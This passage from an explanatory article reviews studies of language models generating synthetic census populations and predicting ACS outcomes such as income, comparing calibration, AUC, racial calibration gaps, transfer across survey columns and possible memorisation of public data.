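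However, the training did not reliably fix the totals. On the researchers' measure, the error in single columns was 0.22 for GPT-4o, 0.17 and 0.25 for the two trained versions, and 0.01 for copying the sample. The trained models were better at learning which characteristics go together than how common each one is.

Another approach is to keep the invented records unchanged but adjust how much each one counts. Using the ACS, Anderson and colleagues adjusted the weights of the invented people for every census tract, a neighbourhood-sized area, until the totals for age, sex, race, income and education approached the Census Bureau's. This more than halved the average error of GPT-4.1's Mississippi data, from 0.046 to 0.021, although it made the data on body weight less accurate.

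Reweighting can't restore people who are missing from the data, so a dataset with no uninsured people will still have none afterward. Gemini's data did include some, but too few and apparently of the wrong kinds. After reweighting, the correlation between its insurance rates and the ACS rates across tracts was 0.22 in Colorado and 0.26 in Mississippi. Records from the real health survey, reweighted in the same way, reached 0.59 and 0.48. On self-rated health, Gemini's invented records did about as well as the real ones in Mississippi and only somewhat worse in Colorado, so how well the method works depends heavily on the question.

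Tang and colleagues' system, LLMSynthor, corrects the model during generation. After each batch, software compares the invented population with a set of target tables and finds the groups that are too small. It passes these shortfalls to the model, which proposes up to five kinds of record to add and how many of each. The software then draws the records and repeats the comparison, 100 times in all. Because the target tables supply the frequencies, the model only has to supply plausible combinations of characteristics.

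Tang and colleagues tried this with LLMSynthor on about 15,000 South Carolina households from the ACS, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model. They compared it with three statistical methods for generating populations. Among LLMSynthor's households, 13.3% broke at least one consistency rule, such as a child having an adult's job or degree, compared with 57.8% to 96.8% for the other methods. The researchers also used each population to answer 16 policy questions, such as what share of households contain several generations. LLMSynthor had the smallest average error in five of the six groups of questions and came second on mobility.

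This is the best result any of these studies obtained on census households, but it is little evidence of what the model knew beforehand. Tang and colleagues calculated the target tables from the real households, including tables that combined several characteristics, so the loop steered towards facts about the same population they used to grade it. They also didn't report how GPT-4.1-nano did on these households without the loop, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the model and how much from the tables. On the online purchases, where they compared results with and without the loop, it reduced the distance for product category to 0.01.

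A dataset can be described as based on a language model even if the model didn't choose anyone's characteristics. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) examines a million profiles of invented South Koreans published by the chipmaker Nvidia. A statistical model built from official data assigned each person's age, sex, region, schooling and occupation, and a language model wrote only the biography. Across combinations of sex, age group and province, the total variation distance from official figures was between 0.006 and 0.018 for the main sources compared, so no group defined by those three characteristics was off by more than about two percentage points.

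Nvidia had treated some characteristics as unrelated because it lacked data on how they occur together. Song and Hong cite an audit by Bae, which found that combinations of these characteristics did not match official statistics, although each characteristic did on its own.

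## Predicting one person's income from the rest of their record

An invented population can be compared with the census only as a whole, but a researcher can check predictions about real people individually by hiding one answer in each person's record and asking a model for it. In 2024, Cruz and colleagues used the records of 160,000 working Americans to test whether 17 models could predict who earned more than $50,000. Most of the models ranked people by likely income better than a logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million records. But their probabilities were badly off, and base models and instruction-tuned models erred in opposite ways.

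### From a row of codes to a prompt

The PUMS stores each person as a row of codes, such as 3603 for a nursing assistant. Cruz and colleagues' software, folktexts, uses the Census Bureau's codebook to turn each code into a short line of text. They chose a plain bulleted list because earlier work on turning tables into text found that this format worked best.

socialfoundations' *Example*, a demonstration by the research group that maintains folktexts, prints a real row from the 2018 file. With the lettered choices of the 2024 experiment, the prompt for that row would look like this in outline:

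| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | A respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents |
| Age | 59 |
| Class of worker | Employee of a for-profit private company |
| Schooling | Some college, less than one year |
| Marital status | Widowed |
| Occupation | Nursing assistant |
| Place of birth | Illinois |
| Relationship to the household's reference person | Is the reference person |
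| Usual working hours | 40 a week |
| Sex | Female |
| Race | White |
| Question | Total income during the past 12 months |
| Choices | A. Below $50,000; B. Above $50,000 |

The recorded answer is "below". Her level of schooling is one of those that people report least consistently. The risk score is the rescaled probability of the letter beside "above". Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the choices in both orders and averaged the scores, which cancels much of the bias toward the letter A.

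They took their five tasks from folktables, an earlier collection of prediction problems built on the ACS:

| Task | Hidden answer | People included | Facts in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Employed, over 16 | 10 |
| ACSEmployment | Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 16 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 19 |
| ACSMobility | Moved home in the past year | Aged 18 to 35 | 20 |
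| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 14 |

Income is the default task and the one Cruz and colleagues analyse most closely. The 2018 file has 1,664,500 suitable records, according to Fairlearn's *ACSIncome*, a guide to the dataset. Cruz and colleagues set aside 160,000 of these at random for testing and used the rest to fit two baselines, a logistic regression and XGBoost, the decision-tree method that had separated invented census rows from real ones. They gave the language models no examples.

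### Good rankings, poor probabilities

These are some of the results when the researchers read the answers from the letter probabilities. "Tuned" means instruction-tuned.

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
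| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Fourteen of the 17 models had a higher AUC than the logistic regression, even though they had never been given a labelled record.

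But the regression is probably a weaker baseline than it sounds. Cruz and colleagues describe occupation, which has over 500 codes, as numerically encoded. A regression that treats those codes as quantities can learn only that pay rises or falls steadily as the code number goes up, while a language model is given the occupation's name, such as "nursing assistant". XGBoost can split the codes into ranges and treat each one differently, so its AUC of 0.90, which no language model reached, is a better guide to how much the ten facts reveal about income.

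The tuned Gemma models, which did worst, answered "above" for everyone and were right 37% of the time, so 37% of the people in the test earned more than $50,000. A baseline program that always answered "below" would therefore be right 63% of the time. Seven of the 17 models were less accurate than that, and only three, all tuned Mistral models, were more accurate than the regression, which was right 74% of the time.

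The tuned Gemma 7B is an extreme case of a model that ranks people well but gets their incomes wrong. It put almost everyone above the income cutoff, but the small differences between its scores ranked people about as well as GPT-4o mini's scores did.

Ignoring the profiles and giving everyone the national rate of 0.37 as their probability would produce a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23. Eight of the 17 models, including GPT-4o mini and the tuned Llama 3 70B, scored worse than this when their probabilities were taken at face value.

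Larger models generally had a higher AUC, but they weren't reliably better calibrated. Calibration depended more on which company had made the model than on its size.

### Hedging and exaggeration

ECE measures the size of the errors and ignores their direction. Cruz and colleagues therefore also calculated what they call confidence bias. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to whichever answer it favours, so 0.9 for "above" and 0.1 for "above" both count as 90% confidence. The researchers sort people into bins by score, subtract the accuracy in each bin from the average confidence, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size. Because the differences keep their signs, the bins drop out of the sum:

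confidence bias = average confidence − accuracy

The base version of Llama 3 70B had a bias of −0.07, and the tuned version had a bias of 0.22. Since the base model was right 70% of the time and the tuned model 69%, these figures imply average confidences of about 63% and 91%, respectively. The two versions ranked people equally well, so instruction tuning made this model much more confident without improving its predictions of income.

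In the other pairs, base models also gave nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, while tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The two versions of Yi 34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, differed least.

It's possible to work out roughly how spread out the scores should have been. For perfectly calibrated scores,

Brier score = p(1 − p) − variance of the scores

where p is the overall rate. XGBoost was almost perfectly calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.13, so the variance of its scores was about 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. For the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, the standard deviation was never above 0.06, however much of the profile the researchers supplied. For the tuned version it went as high as 0.41. The base model was behaving as if the profile said very little about income, and the tuned model as if it came close to settling the matter.

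A model whose scores cluster near the middle can rank people well and still have low accuracy. The base Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.81 but an accuracy of 0.38, so it must have classed nearly everyone as a high earner. If all of a model's scores lie between 0.5 and 0.6, a cut-off of 0.5 classes everyone as a high earner, but a cut-off of 0.56 might separate high earners from low earners fairly well. Finding a better cut-off requires some records with known incomes. The commands in socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, a later project with the same task, use 2,000 records for this.

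The tuned models gave scores near 0 or 1 on the income task. Even a predictor with complete information about the American labour market should often give a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, because people with the same ten characteristics earn different amounts. Ordinary benchmarks can easily hide this problem. An exam question has one right answer, so a model that has learned the answer should be close to certain, and overconfidence looks like an overestimate of what the model has learned.

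### Asking for a number instead of a letter

The researchers then asked instead for the probability, as a number between 0 and 1, that the person's income was above $50,000. To stop models from starting with a sentence, folktexts supplies the characters "0." and takes the most likely number token in each of two steps. If those tokens are "7" and then "0", the score is 0.70.

| Model | ECE, letters | ECE, number | AUC, letters | AUC, number |
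|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

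Calibration improved in all nine tuned models except Yi. GPT-4o mini then had the lowest ECE of all 17 models. Its Brier score fell from 0.24, slightly worse than predicting the national rate for everyone, to 0.16, better than the logistic regression's 0.18. Both versions of Mixtral 8x7B and the tuned Mixtral 8x22B also beat the regression. GPT-4o mini evidently contained reasonably accurate information about how incomes vary that its letter probabilities did not reflect.

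Base models changed less consistently. Five of the eight became better calibrated and three became worse. The two kinds of model also partly swapped places, with base models now more overconfident than tuned models, which were about neutral.

However, the ranking became slightly worse, with AUC falling in 15 of the 17 models, usually by a few hundredths. Cruz and colleagues suggest that ties caused the drop, since each model wrote only a handful of different numbers and AUC counts a tied pair as half correct.

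Some base models lost much more. Llama 3 8B's AUC dropped from 0.81 to 0.63, even though its ECE improved from 0.25 to 0.14. Gemma 2B ended up with an AUC of 0.50, an accuracy of 0.63, and a Brier score and ECE of 0.37 each, the same scores it would get by predicting a probability near zero for everyone.

In 2024, asking a chat model for a number was clearly the better way to get probabilities, though the letters worked slightly better for just sorting people by likely income.

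### Removing facts from the profile

A regression fitted to ten facts has to be refitted if one is missing, but a researcher can remove a fact from a language model's prompt by deleting a line. Cruz and colleagues used this to vary how much information was available about the person. They began with only place of birth and race, which are weak predictors of income, and added two facts at a time until the profile was complete.

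Each addition improved the ranking for every model tested except the two versions of Gemma 2B. Both versions of Mixtral 8x7B also gave less confident answers for shorter profiles, as they should, but the tuned version spread its scores too widely. A calibrated predictor given only a place of birth and a race would score most people fairly close to 0.37, yet the standard deviation of the tuned model's scores was at least 0.16 at every step.

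For base models, calibration tended to get worse as the profile grew. This can happen when a model hedges by keeping its scores near 0.5. When the profile reveals almost nothing, everyone's chance is close to 0.37, so a score near 0.5 is off by about 0.13. Suppose a longer profile separates people into two equal halves, with true rates of 0.10 and 0.64, and the model moves its scores only to 0.45 and 0.55. It ranks people better than before, but the average gap between score and true rate rises to 0.22 because the scores moved far too little.

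Tuned models showed no clear trend.

The researchers also measured how much the models relied on each fact by shuffling one column at a time among the people in the test and recording how far AUC fell. A nursing assistant, for example, might get a surgeon's occupation but keep the rest of their record. The Llama 3 models depended more on occupation than XGBoost did, and XGBoost depended more on working hours and age. That fits the idea that language models gain most from facts whose meaning is in the words. Race had the lowest average importance of the ten facts. The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model relied on similar facts.

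### Calibration by race

Low importance for race did not guarantee equal treatment of racial groups. Cruz and colleagues checked calibration separately for White, Black and Asian people, the three largest racial categories in the data. Within each group, they sorted people into ten bins by score and compared each bin's average score with the share of its members who earned more than $50,000.

The gaps were largest for the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. On average, Mixtral scored Black individuals 0.17 lower than Asian individuals with the same true chance of a high income, and Yi scored them 0.13 lower. "True chance" here means the share of high earners among people with similar scores, since one person's chance can't be observed. If a lender used Mixtral's scores with a fixed cut-off, a Black applicant would need a considerably better chance of a high income than an Asian applicant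 to pass.

The other tuned models showed the same tendency more weakly, and for GPT-4o mini the differences shrank when the researchers asked for a number. Some base models had the opposite bias.

The researchers compared all the models by signed calibration error, which is a group's average score minus the share of the group that earned more than $50,000. A positive value means the model overestimated that share. The signed error was higher for Black people than for White or Asian people in base models, and lower in tuned models except the two tuned Gemma models, which predicted that everyone earned more than $50,000.

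Much of that split could arise without any difference in how the models treat race. Suppose that everyone works in one of two kinds of job, with a 30% or 70% chance of earning more than $50,000, and that the chance depends only on the job. In one group, half the people have the better-paid jobs. In the other, a quarter do. Three models look only at the job:

| Model | Score for lower-paid jobs | Score for better-paid jobs | Signed error, group with half in better-paid jobs | Signed error, group with a quarter |
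|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | +0.075 |
| Exaggerating | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |

The hedging model overestimates the chance of a high income for people unlikely to have one. The poorer group has more of these people, so the model overestimates that group's chances overall. The exaggerating model underestimates the same people's chances. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the difference between base and tuned models, since high earners in the data are disproportionately Asian and low earners disproportionately Black.

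Exaggeration combined with unequal incomes can't explain everything. In the invented example, people with the same score have the same chance of a high income whichever group they belong to, so the two groups have identical calibration curves. For Mixtral and Yi, the two groups' curves differed. But the paper doesn't explain how it averaged the gaps to get 0.17 and 0.13. If those figures are differences in signed error, some of each could come from exaggeration combined with unequal incomes.

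### What a gap between groups can show

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined when a model's worse performance for one group means that it has learned less about that group or is biased against it. They asked how the best possible predictor would perform in each group under different assumptions about how the groups differ.

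The perfect model in the job example is such a predictor, but it would still fail a common fairness test. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels people in better-paid jobs as high earners. It therefore identifies 70% of the high earners in the better-off group but only 44% of those in the poorer group, where a larger share of high earners have jobs that usually pay less. It also wrongly labels 30% of the better-off group's low earners as high earners, compared with 12.5% in the poorer group. More knowledge about the two jobs would not remove these gaps, because the model has no error to correct.

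Accuracy has the same problem. The best predictor is right half the time in a group where everyone has a 50% chance of a high income, but 90% of the time in a group where everyone has a 10% chance. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted XGBoost to the same income data but had it choose among ten income brackets. It was right 31% of the time, and its accuracy differed by up to 5.7 percentage points between racial groups. A language model with a gap of that size might be predicting as well as the data allow. In a later step, Liu and colleagues had a language model choose a bracket using XGBoost's predictions. Because some people's incomes were harder to predict than others', they adjusted for that difficulty when they compared groups.

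For calibration, however, the census test has an advantage because race is one of the ten facts in the income prompt. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible predictor with access to group membership is calibrated within every group, as long as the data represent the population of interest. Higher average pay among Asian Americans therefore doesn't justify the calibration gaps in Mixtral and Yi, because a better model with the same prompt wouldn't have them. XGBoost's fit to the data suggests that much better probabilities were possible.

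If the prompt left out race, the best predictor would be calibrated in each racial group only if people with the same profile had the same chance of a high income whatever their race. If employers paid Black workers less for the same job, hours and schooling, a predictor without information about race would overestimate Black workers' incomes and underestimate other people's. Deleting race from the prompt can therefore create or remove a calibration gap.

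Even when a gap reveals an error, it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a model ignores race but gives registered nurses and truck drivers the same score of 0.5, when 70% of the nurses and 30% of the drivers are high earners. If one racial group has more nurses and another has more drivers, the model's scores will be too low for the first group and too high for the second. Someone looking only at calibration by race would see what looks like racial bias, but the remedy would be better information about the two occupations.

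The direct way to test whether a model uses race is to change only the race in each prompt and measure how much the score changes. Cruz and colleagues' shuffling test came close, but they measured the effect on AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank people. If a model lowered the score of everyone in a small group by 0.1, most pairs of people would stay in the same order, so AUC might barely change. The low importance of race is therefore weak evidence that the models did not use it.

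Pfohl and colleagues also suggest weighting the people in each group so that the groups have the same mix of profiles. If pay depends only on the profile and a gap disappears after weighting, the different mixes caused the gap. But with ten facts and 500 occupations, many profiles in one group will have no close match in another.

The income task includes only people with jobs, so it doesn't test how a model would treat someone out of work. Some of the recorded incomes are also estimates that the Census Bureau took from a similar respondent when someone left the question blank. If the Bureau did this more often for one group, or matched people on characteristics that predict income less accurately in that group, some of the gap between the model's predictions and the recorded incomes would come from errors in the records. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such errors from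 the observed data alone without knowing how they arose.

The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary. According to Fairlearn's guide, the choice of threshold affects how much groups differ in the share of people above it, which is why the dataset's creators let users set their own. The effect of hedging and exaggeration on a group depends on how many of its members earn well above or below the threshold, so a model that seems harsh on a group at $50,000 might not seem so at $30,000.

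A model that passed all these checks could still do harm, because a perfectly calibrated score reproduces whatever pay gaps exist in the population. Cruz and colleagues say that calibration reveals little about the effect of using a score to make decisions, and they don't offer their tests as sufficient grounds for using one that way.

### Evidence from newer models

The 2024 results come from models that are now old, and nobody appears to have published a full set of calibration results on the income task for models from 2025 or 2026. The evidence on these newer models consists of related studies and very small tests.

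*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found similarly useful rankings and poor calibration across a wider collection of datasets, using models of the same generation, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. It also found that predictions close to 0 or 1 were more often right than those in the middle, even though the probabilities themselves were inaccurate, so a user could accept the confident predictions and use another method for the rest.

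*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, the largest follow-up, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, including the income task, to see whether they make the same decisions about the same people. Their decisions were similar, but the models rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's decisions, so one model's prediction for the nursing assistant may depend partly on how the researcher lays out her record.

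The software that runs a model can also affect the results. When the maintainers of folktexts moved it to a faster system, they compared the old and new versions on 38 model and prompt combinations, including newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. According to socialfoundations' *Updates*, the two versions agreed closely on 36 of them. But for one small Qwen3 model, AUC differed by 0.19 and ECE by 0.27, because the old system had produced only three distinct scores for the whole test.

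The maintainers' demonstration from June 2026 used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Requests for a bare number work badly through the companies' chat interfaces, so the maintainers had the model reason step by step and finish with a percentage. It gave the nursing assistant a 5% chance of having an income above $50,000, and her income was below that. The maintainers tested 83 records, which took about 17 seconds each. At that pace, testing the original 160,000 one at a time would take a month.

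GPT-5-mini's AUC was 0.83, its accuracy 0.77 and its ECE 0.13. A sample of 83 people is far too small to establish that it ranked people as well as GPT-4o mini had when asked for a number, or that it was less well calibrated, as these figures suggest. The margin of error on the accuracy is about nine percentage points either way, and with so few people in each bin, even perfect probabilities would probably produce an ECE of between 0.05 and 0.1. The model wrongly put 15 people above the line and only four below it.

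Reasoning step by step may not reduce overconfidence much. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had models estimate unknown quantities and give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, and longer reasoning did not consistently improve this. Letter probabilities haven't become more trustworthy on other tasks either. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), GPT-4o inferred voters' race from their names, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.03 for a simple classifier trained on labels from a language model.

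The GPT-5-mini demonstration also reported a gap between racial groups that looks alarming, but the worst-served group had at most three high earners. The model correctly identified 91% of high earners in the best-served group and none in the worst-served group. It missed only four high earners in the whole test, and at least one of them was in the best-served group.

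## Whether success on one census question carries over to others

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, by Ren and colleagues, found little evidence across 316 tasks that a model that predicts one column of a dataset well will do about as well on another. GPT-4o mini ranked people well by income, but that gives researchers little reason to expect similar success on another column of the same file, such as commuting time.

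Ren and colleagues took up to 1,000 random rows from each of 31 datasets, which include the five ACS tasks and cover subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. They turned the rows into prompts with folktexts and derived risk scores from the probabilities that four instruction-tuned models assigned to the answer letters. Each cell gives the AUC, with the ECE in brackets.

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
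|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 0.89 (0.13) | 0.89 (0.42) | 0.87 (0.22) | 0.57 (0.26) |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.88 (0.17) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.85 (0.28) | 0.81 (0.10) |
| Public health insurance | 0.72 (0.29) | 0.72 (0.22) | 0.70 (0.07) | 0.61 (0.08) |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 0.70 (0.33) | 0.66 (0.37) | 0.66 (0.04) | 0.57 (0.13) |
| Moved home in the past year | 0.56 (0.20) | 0.58 (0.14) | 0.58 (0.12) | 0.53 (0.11) |

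Mistral 7B ranked people usefully on income but barely better than guessing on employment. The other three models did well on both questions, but they also came close to guessing on moving home. With 1,000 rows, the margin of error on these last AUCs is about 0.04 either way, so the differences between the three models are not meaningful.

Calibration carried over even less. Llama's scores were off by an average of 0.28 on income and only 0.04 on commuting, although it ranked people much better on income. On employment, GPT-4o mini had one of the highest AUCs in the table and the worst ECE.

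### Hiding the other columns

Five tasks are too few to show how much performance usually varies within a dataset, so Ren and colleagues made more tasks. They removed each dataset's usual target, sampled ten of the other columns, and had the models predict each column from the rest. The models predicted whether the value was above the median for numerical columns and whether the person had the most common answer for categorical ones.

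In the income data, for example, a model might have to use the nursing assistant's job, schooling and marital status to predict whether she is older than the median worker. After the researchers dropped columns that were mostly blank or too lopsided, 285 extra tasks remained.

Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's AUC and 13% of the variance in Llama's. The rest came from differences between columns of the same dataset. In many datasets, GPT-4o mini scored above 0.9 on one column and worse than guessing on another. For all four models, average AUC on the hidden columns also poorly predicted AUC on the dataset's usual target.

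Anyone who wants a model to answer a question that a survey never asked would naturally check how well it predicts answers to the questions the survey did ask. These results suggest that doing well on those questions is weak evidence that the model will do well on the new one.

Some columns are harder to predict than others for any method, though, and the 19% makes no allowance for that. Suppose two surveys each have an easy column, where the best possible AUC is 0.95, and a hard one, where it is 0.60. A model reaches 95% of the best possible AUC in survey A and 85% in survey B:

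| | Best possible AUC | Model's AUC, survey A | Model's AUC, survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy column | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Hard column | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The model is consistently better at survey A, but only about 6% of the variance in its four AUCs is between the surveys, because the difference between easy and hard columns is much larger. If we divide each AUC by the best possible AUC, all of the variance is between the surveys.

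Ren and colleagues made this adjustment by dividing each model's AUC by that of an XGBoost model trained on real answers. The share of variance that lay between datasets rose to 53% for GPT-4o mini and 48% for Llama, so the models seem to have more relevant information about some subjects than others. The adjustment is rough, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 rather than 0. A model that guesses would reach 91% of XGBoost's AUC if that AUC were 0.55, but 53% if it were 0.95.

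Someone without real survey answers can't train XGBoost, so they can't tell whether the column they care about is easy to predict. The 19% is the relevant figure for them.

### Scores that are too high for everyone

Cruz and colleagues had found that instruction-tuned models usually gave scores too close to 0 and 1 on the income task. Across the 31 datasets, Ren and colleagues often saw a different error, in which a model scored nearly everyone too high or nearly everyone too low, even when it ranked people well. The models seemed to pick up which facts mattered but misjudge how common the outcome was.

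Here is an invented population of three equal groups, with two models predicting who has public health insurance:

| Group | True rate | Exaggerating model | Model that is too high throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Fairly unlikely | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Likely | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both models rank the groups correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.82, the highest possible with this information. Their ECEs are 0.13 and 0.30. The exaggerating model's predictions add up to the correct total, whereas the other's add up to twice the true number of people with public insurance.

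The second fault is easier to correct, because a researcher who knew only the national rate could subtract 0.30 from every score and get perfect probabilities. Real errors won't be so uniform, but a published total would still help correct them. Correcting the exaggerating model requires some records with known answers.

Ren and colleagues say that their findings contradict the overconfidence account. That seems too strong, since many of their models' calibration curves crossed from too high to too low or the reverse. The two accounts also overlap. The tuned Gemma 7B put nearly everyone above $50,000, which counts as overconfidence on Cruz and colleagues' measure, although the scores were too high throughout. A preference for the letter "A" could also contribute, because the prompt template lists the positive answer first.

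### When extreme scores are more reliable

Predictions with scores near 0 or 1 were more reliable on many tasks, but not all. Ren and colleagues measured this with another AUC, the chance that a random correct answer has a more extreme score than a random wrong one. It ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9 across tasks.

The high values came mostly from tasks on which the model ranked people well. On tasks it did badly, an extreme score was little evidence that a prediction was right, or was even evidence that it was wrong. Keeping just the confident predictions therefore works only if the user has another reason to think the model suits the task.

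The spread of a model's scores, which can be measured without real answers, gives some indication of its AUC. Models that gave nearly everyone the same score tended to have low AUCs, and the standard deviation of the scores explained 61% of the variation in AUC between datasets for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. On the tasks where GPT-4o mini's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, its average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. Asking a model to predict its own performance from a description of the task was less informative for GPT-4o and useless for the smaller models.

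All four models were instruction-tuned, and the clue would probably mislead for base models, which can rank people well with scores that hardly vary.

### Newer models on household decisions

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. The closest evidence for current models comes from *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 32 tasks drawn from six American household surveys. None is the ACS, but one task uses records from the decennial census to predict whether someone had moved within five years. The other tasks cover spending, income, jobs, housing and expectations about the economy.

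Most of the prompts include the household's own earlier answers, which no ACS profile has. The "no-change" baseline repeats the household's last answer, which is hard to beat because people's circumstances often stay the same. For tasks that involve a shock, such as a job loss or a tax rebate, it predicts no response to the shock. Huang and colleagues also trained a separate XGBoost model for each task on the information in the prompts.

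| Method | Average rank out of 15 | Error on numerical tasks (no change = 1) | Macro-F1 on categorical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.4 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.8 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.4 | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| No change | 9.9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.5 | 1.30 | 0.35 |

Macro-F1 scores each possible answer separately and averages the results, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Higher is better.

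Fable performed nearly as well as a method trained on real answers to each question, without any such training. But in the third type of task, where households stated probabilities for events such as high inflation, no model improved on the no-change baseline. Households repeated their previous probabilities exactly in about 27% of cases, and the models predicted too much change.

Huang and colleagues describe a clear ranking of models across most tasks, but the ranking was less consistent within topics. GPT-6 Astra had the best average rank of any language model on consumption (4.4). On housing it averaged 8.6, behind GPT-5.6 Luna (5.8), although Luna did much worse overall. The size of the housing gap is uncertain because there are only five housing tasks, each with at most 200 test records.

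Some of the errors were large. In one task, about half the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but Fable, Sol and Astra each predicted continued unemployment for at least 94% of them. None identified any of the workers who had left the labour force. The models gave nearly everyone the same answer, as in the strategy of answering "below" for every individual, and almost nobody would find work in a labour market simulated this way. In another task, the models predicted how much of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while the three models predicted 30% to 40%.

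Fine-tuning tested more directly whether skill at some questions transfers to others. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the 18 tasks that involve no policy or shock and held out the other 14. Fine-tuning and averaging 16 predictions per record together reduced the model's error on new records in the numerical training tasks from 1.14 to 0.87, slightly lower than Fable's 0.89.

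Its numerical error on the held-out tasks also fell, from 1.43 to 1.13, which the researchers count as evidence that the gains generalise. In a sense they do, but this error is still worse than that of predicting that nobody responds to anything. The larger Qwen3.6-27B, which had started near 1, did not improve on these tasks and got clearly worse with single predictions.

### Could the models have memorised the records?

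Researchers have tested models on public files, which may have been in the training data. A model that had memorised a person's row could fill in a hidden answer from that row without being able to predict anyone else's.

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, looked for memorised tables in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models parts of each file and asked for the exact continuation:

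- the next rows after the opening ones;
- the next row after several from a random place in the file;
- one distinctive value missing from a random row;
- the first token of the next row.

A model can't consistently reproduce random values it has never seen, so success is strong evidence of memorisation. Failure is weaker evidence against it, because a model may have memorised values that these prompts don't bring out.

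Both models reproduced the opening rows of Adult, a much older table used for the same $50,000 question, but not rows from elsewhere in it. This may be because people often print a table's first rows in the programming notebooks they post online. Neither model reproduced any part of two tables on income and commuting from the 2022 ACS.

That second result is unsurprising, because the 2022 records came out after most of the versions tested had been trained. It doesn't rule out memorisation of the 2018 file, which had been public for years when Cruz and colleagues used it. But memory can hardly help with the 2022 records, and GPT-4 still did well on them, classifying 78% of incomes correctly when given 20 example records.

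Bordt and colleagues then altered the tables in ways that shouldn't affect a model that is predicting rather than recalling. Changing a few irrelevant digits left GPT-4's accuracy on ACS incomes at 78%, and rewording the column names and categories left it at 77%. On the Titanic passenger list, which GPT-4 had memorised, small changes to the digits and names cut its accuracy from 96% to 82%.

Accuracy on incomes fell to 57% when the ACS column names were replaced with labels such as "X1" and the values were turned into bare numbers. The model evidently depended on what the words mean. Its skill may well come from general information about jobs and pay, including published rates for groups, rather than from recalling a particular person's row.

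Other evidence also suggests that the models were not reciting memorized rows. Ren and colleagues note that a model that had memorized whole rows should be able to fill in any column, yet AUCs varied widely within datasets. Their best model on income, GPT-4o, had an AUC of 0.88, lower than the 0.90 XGBoost reached in Cruz and colleagues' experiment. A model reciting the answers would have scored far higher than either.

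Huang and colleagues compared answers released before and after February 16, 2026, which is later than the training data of most of their models. They found no large, systematic drop on the later answers. Each task had few test records, so they could have missed a small drop.

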